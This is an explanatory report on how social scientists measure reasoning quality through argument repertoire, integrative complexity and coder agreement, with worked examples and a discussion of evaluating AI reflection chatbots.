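# Measuring Reasoning Quality by Argument Repertoire and Integrative Complexity

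## What is being measured, and why measure it?

Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have several ways of judging how well people reason about a public question. In most of them, a person writes or says what they think, and a trained reader scores the text by fixed rules. Argument repertoire is the number of relevant reasons a person can give for their own view and for the opposing one. Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text distinguishes perspectives and connects them. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) applies to discussion and has separate scores for qualities such as justification and respect. Some of this work is decades old. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) lists uses that range from student essays to the writings of monarchs, novelists and disgraced revolutionaries.

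Researchers now also use such measures to evaluate reflection aids, which are tools meant to help a person think an issue through before forming a view. Today these are usually AI chatbots or AI-written prompts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,173 people in the United States. Participants read a short neutral briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, some answered similar questions in writing on their own, and some watched an unrelated video. Afterwards they discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and the main outcome was the DQI score of those discussions.

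### Preferences without an answer key

If the chatbot is meant to help people form better preferences, checking those preferences may seem a more natural way to evaluate it than scoring the discussion.

Li and colleagues did record changes of opinion. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of the people who talked to the chatbot moved on a seven-point scale of agreement with the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video. The researchers didn't count this as success or failure, since a person who moves may have weighed the issue more carefully or may have followed a nudge from the AI. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that the chatbot had not systematically steered anyone. This is fair evidence against a one-way push, but it can't establish whether anyone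 ended up with a better opinion, because there is no agreed standard for correct opinions on facial recognition.

Political scientists have tried to define what makes an opinion good. *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness* (Druckman, 2013) reviews five common criteria and finds problems with each. One criterion is that the opinion be informed, but researchers disagree about which facts a citizen needs and how to test for them. Another is that it rest on deeply held values, but values conflict, and people who endorse civil liberties in general often reject them in particular cases. A third is that it respond to strong arguments, but researchers usually identify strong arguments by asking people which ones they find compelling. Party loyalty is a workable shortcut, but in one experiment people primed to think of the parties as polarised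 followed their own party even when it offered the weaker argument.

The remaining criterion is consistency. Druckman describes an experiment in which people read an argument for or against universal health care and, a month later, an argument for the other side. Those who had read nothing in between sided with the argument they had read last. Those who had seen the first argument repeated, or had chosen their own reading in the meantime, kept their first position and rejected the second argument. The order of the arguments was random, so this second group would have held the opposite opinion just as firmly if they had read the other argument first.

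Druckman concludes that people cannot agree on what makes the substance of an opinion good, and proposes that researchers study how people form opinions, especially whether they are trying to be accurate or to defend what they already think. This is attractive for work on reflection aids because supporters and opponents of a policy can agree that someone weighed the arguments fairly while disagreeing about the person's conclusion. It still relies on the value judgement that careful weighing is better than loyalty or instinct.

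Medicine has the same difficulty in a milder form. The National Academy of Medicine's *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care* quotes Jay Katz of Yale Law School, who wrote that "No single right decision exists" about how to live with health and illness. Researchers who evaluate decision aids for patients therefore check whether the patient knows the options and whether the treatment fits the patient's own goals. That works fairly well when it is up to the patient to set the goals. On a public question, people are often still working out their goals, and the result also affects others.

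One could also wait and ask the person later whether they endorse what happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences change while people interact with AI, formalises this as reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end of it. Then $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$ is the person's dissatisfaction in retrospect. It is high when, by those final preferences, they would judge some readily available change to $\tau$ an improvement, and low when they stand by what happened. This captures regret, which a snapshot of opinion misses. But if an aid has shaped the final preferences, the person may approve of its influence for that very reason, and a study that ends after half an hour cannot ask the person later.

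### From a score to a better preference

So researchers examine the reasoning, and hope that it stands in for the preference. An experiment with random assignment can show directly that an aid raised a score. To conclude that it helped people form better preferences, one has to make two further inferences:

higher score → better thinking → better preference

The step from score to thinking fails if people can produce what coders look for without doing the thinking it is supposed to indicate, a problem called surface compliance in this report. The step from thinking to preference can fail even when the thinking is real. Someone may reason carefully from false information, or may reason well and end up with the preference they started with, in which case it is not obvious what has improved. The two steps also need different evidence, because signs that a person really did consider more of the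 issue support only the first.

The number of reasons a person gives is easy to confuse with the quality of their opinion. *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (Cappella, Price and Nir, 2002) introduced a count of reasons as a measure of "opinion quality". That label is natural if having reasons is part of what makes an opinion good. But a reader could take it to mean that people with more reasons hold better opinions, without examining the steps needed to get from the count to that conclusion.

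An example helps distinguish the steps. Suppose a town asks its residents whether to close the main street to cars. Here are three invented answers.

> Answer A: "Yes, close it. Cars are dangerous and noisy."

> Answer B: "Yes, close it. Cars are dangerous and noisy. But the shops may lose customers who drive, and disabled people need to be dropped off at the door."

> Answer C: "Yes, close it. Cars are dangerous and noisy. But the shops may lose customers who drive, and disabled people need to be dropped off at the door. Most deliveries and drop-offs come before ten in the morning, though, so closing the street after ten would keep most of the benefit and cause few problems."

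Most readers will feel that the answers get better from A to C. That leaves open whether a scoring scheme can capture the feeling, and whether the feeling is about the residents' thinking, their writing or their view of the street.

### Content coding and coder agreement

Content coding means assigning scores or categories to text by written rules, called a codebook, so that different coders should reach the same result. Suppose the codebook contains the question "Does the answer mention a drawback of the position it defends?" and a resident writes "some people will complain". One coder takes this as a drawback and another as a forecast, so the codebook needs a further rule to settle it. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, recommend writing a formal codebook, training the coders, having several of them code each text, measuring their agreement with a correction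 for chance, and using the disagreements to clarify the concept. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, coders of integrative complexity usually qualify at the end of a workshop of up to two weeks, once they reach 85% agreement, or a correlation of .85, with an expert.

Coder agreement, in the definition of Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, is the extent to which independent judges make the same coding decisions. The simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which they match. Its weakness is that two people who code at random will match fairly often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of the University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen's Kappa)*,

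$$\kappa = \frac{Pr(a) - Pr(e)}{1 - Pr(e)}$$

where $Pr(a)$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree and $Pr(e)$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, and 0 or less when the coders do no better than chance.

Take ten more invented answers about the main street. Two coders decide, for each one, whether it mentions a drawback.

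| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 5 | 1 |
| Coder 1: no | 1 | 3 |

They agree on eight answers out of ten, so $Pr(a) = 0.8$. Each coder answers "yes" six times and "no" four times. By chance they would both say "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "no" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes $Pr(e) = 0.52$. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

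Now suppose that drawbacks are rare. Each coder finds a drawback in only one of the ten answers, and they pick different answers. They still agree on eight out of ten, but chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. In all eight agreements both coders said "no", so they never agreed that a drawback was present, which is what the researchers wanted to find. This matters for reasoning measures because the more sophisticated features of an argument tend to be less common.

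For scales such as the 1 to 7 scale of integrative complexity, researchers often report a correlation instead, which gives some credit when two coders' scores are close but not identical. But a correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between coders. If one coder always gives a text exactly one point more than the other, their scores correlate perfectly but never match.

### Validity

Agreement between coders shows that the rules are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way, but it doesn't show that the score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, two coders could agree perfectly on the number of words in each answer, and no one would call that count a measure of thought. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of tests for language models, traces formal work on construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers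 needed tests for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. Quality of thinking clearly can't be verified directly either.

*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives the simplest and most demanding definition: a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The causal requirement becomes important when some people use a reflection aid. Among residents who answer the town's question without help, differences in score might come largely from differences in how much they have thought. If half of them are given a chatbot that asks what the other side would say, the chatbot can also cause differences in score, because it can change what they write whether or not it changes how they think. A measure can therefore be valid for comparing unaided people with one another and still mislead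 researchers who compare aided with unaided people.

Researchers cannot observe the causation, so they collect indirect signs of it, which Desai and colleagues sort into six kinds. The scores should look plausible on inspection (face validity) and cover every important part of the concept (content validity). They should match accepted measurements of the same concept (convergent validity) and not measure a related one instead (discriminant validity). Length is a particular concern here, because Suedfeld and colleagues report that integrative complexity scores rise with the number of words and the length of sentences, though these account for only a small part of the variation. Finally, the scores should fit what theory predicts (hypothesis validity) and correlate with outside outcomes that ought to be related to them (predictive validity).

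Few studies collect more than one kind of validation. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. Eight tasks had no validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. By far the most common kind was a comparison with existing labels, often from human coders. This comparison is worth making, but if the human scheme misses something about good thinking, a computer that reproduces the human scores will miss it too.

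### Structure and truth

Integrative complexity measures the structure of thought, and coders ignore the content. Answer C depends on the factual claim that most deliveries and drop-offs come before ten. If a traffic count showed that most come in the afternoon, the proposal would lose much of its appeal, but the answer's structure would not change. The argument also has a gap, because closing the street after ten does not help shops whose customers arrive by car at three.

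Coders of argument repertoire judge the content of a reason only for relevance, meaning that people acknowledge it in public debate as a plausible reason. They do not check whether it is accurate. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* reproduces an example from Cappella and colleagues in which a person favours the Republican party because its policies "favored the poor over the rich". This may be a mistake, or the person may believe that wealth at the top trickles down, and a coder cannot tell which from one written sentence. Cappella and colleagues left accuracy to ordinary knowledge questions. That was sensible for a survey, but it means that a person can earn a high count with reasons that are mostly wrong.

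Complex reasoning can also accompany moral error. In *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993) recall a study of American politics before the Civil War. Integratively simple thinkers were over-represented among the extreme defenders of slavery and also among the abolitionists, who were right. The complex thinkers clustered in the centre, among politicians who sought compromises that would avoid war and preserve the union but let slavery continue in many states.

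### Ability and habit

A score from a text records what a person did on one occasion, which may fall well short of what they can do. The resident who wrote answer A may know that disabled people need to reach the shops, but may have been in a hurry or thought the point too obvious to mention. Tetlock and colleagues include this ambiguity in their definition of integrative complexity, which is the "capacity and willingness" both to tolerate different points of view and to find links between them.

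Integrative complexity scores vary a good deal with the occasion. Suedfeld and colleagues think it highly probable that time pressure, distraction and fatigue lower them, and they report higher scores for written than for spoken material and for texts that people had time to plan. Much of the later research therefore treats integrative complexity as a state. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of studies, reserves the name "conceptual complexity" for the stable trait.

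The wording of the question also affects what is measured. Cappella and colleagues asked people directly why others might take the opposite view of a political party, which makes argument repertoire closer to a test of ability. An open question like the town's is closer to a measure of habit, because it doesn't prompt residents to bring up the other side.

A chatbot that invites people to imagine an opponent's reasoning turns the open question into something like the direct one. If a resident then moves from answer A to answer B, the aid may have taught them to look for drawbacks, or it may only have prompted them to say what they already knew. The setting can also have an effect. Druckman reports that people form an opinion differently when they merely expect to have to justify it. To find out whether a habit has changed, researchers need an unaided test, meaning one given after the aid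 is gone, preferably with an open question about a different street.

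## How is argument repertoire counted?

Argument repertoire is a simplified version of an older and more demanding test. In *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn reserved the highest level for people who could offer several explanations with genuine evidence, think of counterarguments, and then decide in favour of their own explanation. To elicit evidence, Kuhn had to interview people face to face and ask a series of follow-up questions, and even then they offered little. Cappella and colleagues wanted a measure that would fit in a survey. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, they regarded evidence and coherence as plausible parts of a good repertoire but left both out and kept the reasons on each side.

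### From answers to points

They used the measure in a web survey of Americans in February and March 2000, at the start of a year-long study of the presidential campaign. It has four steps:

1. The respondent rates a political party on a four-point scale from favourable to unfavourable.
2. The respondent writes down their reasons for that view.
3. The respondent writes down why other people might take the opposite view.
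4. Coders give one point for each relevant reason, whichever side it supports, and add up the points.

Respondents did this for the Republicans and again for the Democrats, so they answered four open questions in all. A four-point scale has no midpoint, so everyone has to lean at least slightly one way. The third step depends on this, because people can't say what the opposite of their view would be if they don't have one.

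The relevance rule excludes remarks such as a respondent saying that they like Republicans or know some. To apply it, a coder has to know which reasons people use in the debate. *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (Menon, Zhang and Perrault, 2020) counted arguments about immigration in Singapore. One of its two coders was a working professional who had lived there for over three years and knew the issue.

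Coders also need a rule for repetition. Menon and colleagues counted only non-redundant arguments, and they counted an argument once if it appeared on both sides. If a resident writes that closing the main street would hurt the shops, and later that keeping it open would protect them, that is one argument. It is harder to decide where one argument ends and the next begins. Most coders would probably count "Cars are dangerous and noisy" as two arguments, but a codebook could also treat it as a single complaint about traffic. Either rule works within a study, but totals are hard to compare between studies that use different rules.

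Coders seem able to apply these rules consistently. Cappella and colleagues describe their measure as reliable, and Menon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 for arguments in favour of immigration and 0.79 for arguments against it. These values are good for a count, because unweighted kappa treats a difference of one reason as complete disagreement.

### Who gives many reasons?

People with high scores tend to be older and better educated. They know more about politics, take more interest in it, follow the news more closely, talk about politics more often and feel more committed to their party. These patterns are roughly what one would expect if the count measures familiarity with political argument, and Cappella and colleagues take them as evidence of construct validity.

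Argument repertoire also predicts who takes part in discussions. After the opening survey, the researchers invited some respondents to monthly online discussions. *Citizens Deliberating Online* (Price, 2009), which reviews this project and a later one on health care reform, reports that argument repertoire was the most powerful predictor of attendance. Those with a larger repertoire also wrote more in the discussions. The relationship is modest, because even the best models, some with as many as thirty predictors, explained less than 20% of the variation in attendance in the campaign study and less than 10% in the health care study.

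Willingness to write may explain part of these correlations. To score well, people had to type reasons into a web form, and to take part in the discussions they had to type opinions into a chat room, which in the campaign study meant using an infrared keyboard and a television set. Someone who enjoys typing out their views, or at least doesn't mind it, will do more of both. Education and political interest probably make people more willing to answer an open question as well as better able to. The correlations are therefore consistent with a measure of knowledge alone or of knowledge mixed with willingness to write, and an evaluation of a reflection aid would need to separate knowledge from willingness.

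### Does disagreement teach people reasons?

*Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* (Price, Cappella and Nir, 2002) is a companion paper based on the same opening survey. Among 1,684 respondents, those who reported more exposure to disagreement in political conversation gave more reasons, particularly reasons why others might disagree with them. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for many other variables, including how often people talked about politics.

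Price and colleagues conclude that disagreement contributes to the ability to produce reasons, which is plausible because people who hear the other side's case may remember it. But they measured conversations and reasons in a single survey, so the influence could run the other way. People who already understand their opponents may find arguing with them less unpleasant and so do it more often. An unmeasured trait, such as curiosity, may also lead people both to seek out disagreement and to collect reasons.

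The measure of disagreement adds another difficulty because it relies on respondents' own reports of their conversations. If two people sat through the same family dinner, the one who knew the other side's arguments would be more likely to notice when an uncle made one.

A second survey does not remove these problems. Mutz (2002), in *Cross-Cutting Social Networks*, used separate national data to examine whether people with politically mixed circles know more of the rationales for opposing views. Price's chapter cites the two studies together as evidence that they do. Mutz (2026), in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere*, warns that evidence from a single point in time is a relatively weak basis for a theory.

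The online discussions provide somewhat better evidence, because the researchers measured the same people before and after. Of the 1,684 respondents, they randomly assigned 915 to be invited to the discussions, 139 to take a series of surveys without discussions, and the rest to take surveys only at the beginning and end. People who attended discussions had larger repertoires afterward than people who did not, even when the researchers adjusted for starting scores and for each person's likelihood of attending, estimated from dozens of survey answers. Cappella and colleagues add that the higher scores were on the issues the groups had discussed, as one would expect if people picked up reasons in the discussions.

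Invitations were random, but the invited people chose whether to attend, and typically only 30% to 40% did. The statistical adjustment can make attenders and non-attenders comparable only on characteristics the survey measured. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the estimated effect, since most of the invited people missed any given discussion.

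Even clear evidence that attendance increased argument repertoire would not show that disagreement caused the increase. The researchers created twenty liberal, twenty conservative and twenty mixed groups, which could in principle test whether it did. But Price reports that almost all the groups, including the like-minded ones, produced a reasonable balance of arguments for and against on most issues, so people can apparently learn opposing arguments from those who share their views.

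### Adding up the two sides

Among the three answers about closing the main street to cars, Answer A gives two reasons for closing it, danger and noise, and none against, so it scores two points. Answer B adds two reasons against, lost customers and disabled people's need to reach the door, so it scores four.

Answer C contains everything in B and then proposes closing the street only after ten in the morning, when most deliveries and drop-offs are over. A coder could reasonably decide that this proposal responds to reasons already on the list and adds no new one, so C also earns four points. Another coder might count it as a third reason in favour and give C five. The resident could have earned that fifth point just as well by mentioning exhaust fumes. Argument repertoire gives no credit for bringing the two sides together, which is what most readers will like about C and what coders of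 integrative complexity look for.

The sum also doesn't show which side the reasons support. A resident who gives four reasons for closing the street and none against gets the same total as one who gives two of each. This is acceptable for measuring how much people have to say about the street, but it is a serious flaw for measuring whether they understand their opponents.

There are several other ways to combine the counts. Let $x$ be the number of reasons for one's own view and $y$ the number for the opposing view.

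| Reasons given (own + opposing) | Sum: $x+y$ | Opposing share: $y/(x+y)$ | Smaller count: $\min(x,y)$ | Difference: $x-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0 (answer A) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 + 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 + 2 (answers B and C) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 + 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

The opposing share is a ratio, and it distinguishes 4 + 0 from 2 + 2. But it is 0.5 both for someone with one reason on each side and for someone with ten on each side, and it is undefined for someone who writes nothing. It can also fall when a person learns more. A resident who starts with 2 + 2 and discovers four more good reasons for closing the street drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

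The smaller of the two counts is high only when a person can give many reasons for both sides, so nobody can raise it by adding reasons for the view they already hold. However, it discards much of the information and depends heavily on single coding decisions. If a coder rules one of the opposing reasons in answer B irrelevant, the sum falls from four to three, while the smaller count falls from two to one.

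The difference between the number of reasons a person gives for their own side and the number they give for the other side indicates how one-sided their reasons are. This makes it useful for studying myside bias, the tendency to produce reasons for one's own side. It is a poor measure of knowledge because a person who gives five reasons on each side scores zero, and so does a person who gives none.

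It seems best to report the two counts separately and add a combined score only if the research question requires one. Readers can then calculate any of the other formulas themselves. Price and colleagues needed separate counts to report that disagreement is especially associated with knowing the other side's reasons. In an evaluation of a reflection aid, separate counts would also show when people gain one opposing reason and drop one of their own, which leaves the sum unchanged.

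### Asking for reasons and finding them

Researchers have also counted reasons in people's online posts, without asking them for reasons on both sides. This is convenient because the text already exists, but it changes what the count means.

Price, Nir and Cappella (2006), in *Normative and Informational Influences in Online Political Discussions*, counted the arguments in one round of online campaign discussions. In October 2000, 306 people in sixty groups spent about twelve minutes of their chat on the tax plans of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Coders checked every statement, separating arguments from bare preferences. "As long as we don't use it all, cut taxes" expressed a preference but gave no reason. A statement that Gore would spend the budget surplus on government programmes while Bush would return some of it to taxpayers contained two arguments, one against Gore's plan and one for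 Bush's. After the researchers refined the rules by discussing disagreements, the coders' agreement on whether a statement contained an argument reached kappas between 0.75 and 0.78.

What people argued depended most on which plan they had preferred beforehand. With prior preference held constant, they made more arguments for a candidate's plan when others in the group were arguing for it, so the same person would presumably have posted different reasons in a different chat room. That isn't a problem for this study, which was about social influence, but it means an argument missing from someone's posts is weak evidence that they don't know it. They may have thought it wouldn't help their case, or someone else may have already made it. Across the campaign discussions, people backed just under 40% of their statements of opinion with an argument, which doesn't mean they had no reasons for the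 rest.

The survey procedure rules out most of these explanations because it asks people directly for the opposing reasons. The person who wrote answer A might then have scored four points, the same as the person who wrote answer B. Direct questions are better for measuring whether people understand their opponents, while counting the points in posts is better for measuring what other readers of a discussion will encounter. Comparing a count from posts before people use an aid with a count from direct questions afterwards would be a mistake, because the change in method could raise the count by itself.

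The experiment by Menon and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two procedures. Eighty people, nearly all undergraduates, read a post suggesting that the government should pay companies to hire more Singaporeans, and wrote a reply. The researchers varied whether the reply form showed a bar that filled up as people typed, reaching its end at 400 words, and whether it had a single box or separate boxes for position, explanation and evidence. They also varied whether people had to say if they wanted the original poster to answer them. Each of the eight combinations went to ten people.

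Participants gave 5.77 arguments on average. Those with the word-count bar gave 6.50, and those without it gave 5.05. Those with three boxes gave 6.40, and those with one box gave 5.15. The two features worked best together, with people who had both giving 7.80 arguments and people who had neither giving 4.90. These last two groups had only twenty people each, so the exact size of the difference between them is uncertain. The question about a reply had no significant effect on the count by itself. Menon and colleagues later write that the three boxes affected only the length of replies, which contradicts their own results.

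It is unclear which text these arguments came from. Menon and colleagues describe the count as an analysis of the replies, but they don't say whether the coders also included answers to a later task. After posting, every participant had to give arguments for and against the government's immigration policy, which is much closer to the survey procedure. One result suggests that the coders may have included these answers. The word-count bar raised the number of arguments without making the replies significantly longer, and Menon and colleagues comment that having more ideas does not necessarily make people willing to write more. That comment makes most sense if at least some of the ideas appeared outside the replies.

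If the coders counted the replies, the bar changed what people chose to say in public. If they counted the later answers, it changed how many reasons people produced on request, which is supposed to be the more stable quantity. Either way, people can't have learned anything about immigration from the bar, because it contained no information on the subject. Menon and colleagues suggest that such a cue gives people better access to knowledge they already have. That is possible, but people may simply have tried harder because they took the bar's 400-word endpoint as a sign of how much the researchers expected. Menon and colleagues contrast the result with an earlier study of news articles, in which a statement about the importance of thinking about issues had no significant effect on argument repertoire, so a progress bar may raise the count more than an appeal to reflect does.

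### Truth, strength and importance

Argument repertoire treats all reasons as equal, which is many people's first objection to it. Suppose one resident wants to close the main street because the paving would look nicer, the buses are ugly and there would be room for a Christmas market. Another writes only that drivers have hit two children at the crossing this year. The first resident gets three points and the second gets one, though most people would say the second has the better case. A reason can also earn a point even if it is false.

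The usual reply is that the count measures how many of the reasons in circulation a person knows, just as a vocabulary test measures how many words someone knows and not how well they use them. There is also a practical reason not to weight the reasons by strength: coders would have to decide how much a child's safety matters compared with a shop's income, which is what the residents disagree about. A coder who favoured closing the street could then give higher scores to people who also favoured it.

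This is a good defence of the count as a measure of knowledge, but not as a measure of "opinion quality". In the campaign project, for example, people who attended the online discussions gained significantly in argument repertoire, but their gains in factual knowledge, such as which candidate supported school vouchers, were "modest at best", in Price's words.

The count is also less neutral about content than the reply suggests, because the relevance rule favours familiar reasons. A coder can accept a false claim as plausible because people often repeat it in public debate, yet may reject a true and important one because nobody has made it before. Suppose a resident is the first to notice that closing the main street would send ambulances over a weak bridge. A strict coder could give no point for that reason because it isn't among those people acknowledge in the town's debate.

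## How is integrative complexity scored?

Integrative complexity takes account of how people relate their considerations to each other, which argument repertoire does not. A trained coder reads a passage, usually a paragraph, and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 7 based on differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one perspective on an issue, or more than one dimension of it. Integration means stating how these relate to each other, for example through a trade-off. Integration requires differentiation because there must be at least two perspectives or dimensions to connect.

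### From personality test to archive

The scale comes from a personality test. In 1967 the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert described "conceptual complexity" as a fairly stable personality trait. Suedfeld and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier theory in which people develop through four stages of increasing complexity and can get stuck below the top one. Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum.

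Early researchers used the Paragraph Completion Test, which gave people the opening words of a sentence on a subject such as authority and one to three minutes to write a short essay. In most studies the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2, so Suedfeld and colleagues recommend allowing up to ten minutes per topic, with fewer topics if necessary. A study of a reflection aid that gives people a small text box and two minutes could have the same problem, because nearly everyone might score close to the bottom whether or not the aid helped.

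In 1976 Suedfeld and Rank applied the scale to archival material, which had been written for other purposes. Philip Tetlock, a student of Suedfeld's, did much of the work that followed. Researchers could now track one person over many years, and they found large changes. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, scored 4.60 at the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania, by which time his army was short of men and supplies. Once he had decided to surrender, his score rose to its highest level yet and stayed there for the rest of his life.

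Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock think that people have a customary level of complexity (the trait) and that circumstances move them away from it (the state). Repeated tests support this view. When people write twice on the same kind of subject, their scores correlate in the .80s or .90s, but across different kinds of subject the correlation drops to between the .40s and .70s. So if researchers test people on one policy before they use a chatbot and on another afterwards, some people's scores will change just because the subject changed. A control group that gets the same two policies would show how much of the average change is due to the change of subject.

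### Choosing what to score

Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, scored confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had conducted with 89 members of Parliament in 1967. Tetlock had previously scored speeches by American senators and found it hard to tell whether conservatives thought more simply or only spoke more simply in public. People have less reason to perform in a confidential interview. Tetlock's team randomly drew ten paragraph-sized statements from each transcript, averaging about 80 words each. Three coders scored them without knowing who had spoken or what Tetlock's hypotheses were.

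Drawing passages at random and fixing their number in advance stop researchers from picking passages that suit their theory. Researchers also remove anything that might reveal a passage's source. In a study of a reflection aid, they would have to delete remarks such as "as the chatbot pointed out", but a coder might still guess the source.

Coders cannot score some passages. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* contains eighty practice paragraphs, with official scores from Suedfeld's laboratory and a reason for each. Pure description gets an X, for unscorable, because it contains no judgement whose structure a coder could assess. One paragraph about a pope gets a 1 only because the writer calls him gracious and his statements friendly. Clichés and stock phrases don't count either. If a resident wrote only that the council will discuss the main street on Tuesday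 and that the street has forty shops, a coder would have nothing to score.

A single sentence can raise the score of a whole passage, because coders do not average across sentences. One practice paragraph would clearly score 1 without its last sentence, in which the writer calls a situation both hopeless and highly explosive. The laboratory counts these as two distinct opinions and gives the whole paragraph a 3. This may be one reason longer passages tend to score higher, though in Tetlock's interviews length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores (a correlation of .16).

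### The seven scores

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown et al., 1992) defines anchor scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Below is an invented answer for each anchor to the question "Should a public library fine people for returning books late?"

> Score 1: "Of course it should. You borrowed the book and you knew the date, so bring it back. There's nothing to discuss."

A passage gets a 1 when it shows neither differentiation nor integration. The writer of such a passage applies a single rule, and every sentence supports the same conclusion.

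> Score 3: "Fines get books back to the next reader. They also stop some poor families from borrowing at all."

A score of 3 requires at least two distinct dimensions, here the supply of books and access for the poor. The writer accepts that both matter but doesn't connect them.

> Score 5: "Fines get books back to the next reader, but they also stop some poor families from borrowing at all, and a bigger fine does more of both. I'd keep them small and put up with some late books."

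A score of 5 requires an explicit connection between the dimensions. The writer can weigh a trade-off between them and choose a balance, identify a category that covers both, point out something they share, or explain how they interact.

> Score 7: "Fines bring books back but keep poor families away, and which matters more depends on the book and the borrower. A late return inconveniences other readers if twenty people are waiting for the novel, but not if nobody is. A pound means little to me, but it pays my neighbour's bus fare. So a library should charge for the trouble a delay causes other readers, and never more than the borrower can spare. That means higher fines for new novels and none for old picture books. This stops working when we can't tell who is waiting, and then I would rather lose a book than drive a reader away."

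A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains how the specific connections work. This writer's principle is to charge borrowers for the harm they cause other readers, but no more than they can afford. It explains why the trade-off varies from book to book, and the writer also says where it fails.

Passages score 2, 4 or 6 when the next step is implicit. "Fines are right, though I suppose there are exceptions" would get a 2, because the writer allows for another possibility without saying what it is. "Fines get books back but keep poor families away, so it's a question of balance" would probably get a 4, because it hints at a trade-off without explaining it. A passage that suggests an overarching principle without developing it fully gets a 6.

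Unlike with argument repertoire, listing more considerations raises the score only up to a point. According to the official explanation of one practice paragraph, even a large number of differentiations does not justify a score above 3. A resident who lists eight separate considerations about the main street but connects none of them gets the same score as one who lists two.

High scores seem to be rare. Of the eighty practice paragraphs, 54 have an official score of 3 or less, two have a 6 and none has a 7. The laboratory chose these paragraphs to be difficult, so they are not a fair sample of ordinary writing, but scores on the Paragraph Completion Test are also low.

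Researchers score a person or a period by taking the mean of the passage scores, which is how Lee could score 4.60. Very different sets of scores can have the same mean. Someone with five passages at 1 and five at 5 averages 3, and so does someone who differentiates in all ten passages but never integrates. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 3, where a person notices a second dimension, as equal to the step from 5 to 7, where a person finds a principle behind several connections, though there is no obvious reason why it should be. Researchers could avoid both problems by reporting the share of passages at each level as well as the mean.

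### Scoring the three answers

Answer A should get a 1 because the danger and noise of cars are both reasons for the same opinion, that the main street should be closed. The laboratory does not count a list of reasons for a single opinion as differentiation, as it explains in discussing a paragraph about a pleasant island. A coder could object that "hopeless" and "highly explosive" also look like two complaints about one thing. The paragraph with those phrases got a 3, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile.

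Answer B adds that the shops may lose customers who drive and that disabled people need to be dropped off at the door. It scores a 3 because the resident treats safety, quiet, trade and access as legitimate concerns but doesn't say how they affect each other. "Yes, close it" implies that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a generous coder might see the beginnings of a trade-off and give a 4, but the resident never explains why the benefits matter more. One of Tetlock's examples of a 3 has much the same structure. In it, a politician says that the economy needs a limit on wage increases and that imposing a strict one would be political suicide.

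Answer C, which proposes closing the street only after ten in the morning, scores a 5. The resident reconciles the two sets of concerns by saying that the harm of closing the street depends on the time of day. This matches Tetlock's description of moderate integration as seeing that the effect of one thing on another depends on a third. A strict coder might give a 4 because the resident spends only one sentence on the idea. The answer does not qualify for a 7 because the resident solves one problem without stating a principle that would apply to others.

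B and C both earned four points for argument repertoire, but integrative complexity captures the difference that most readers notice between them. That difference depends on a single sentence, though. If C's coder were strict and B's were generous, both answers would get a 4 for integrative complexity.

### Words as hints

The manual lists words that can alert beginners to a possible score, but these words are neither necessary nor sufficient for that score. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock mention "absolutely" and "everyone agrees" as signs of a 1, and "on the other hand" and "nevertheless" as signs of a 3. For example, an invented answer reads, "Some people say the shops need cars. On the other hand, those people have never had a sensible thought in their lives." This answer scores a 1 despite containing "on the other hand", because the writer mentions the other view only to dismiss it. Differentiation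 requires the writer to treat at least two views or characteristics as legitimate.

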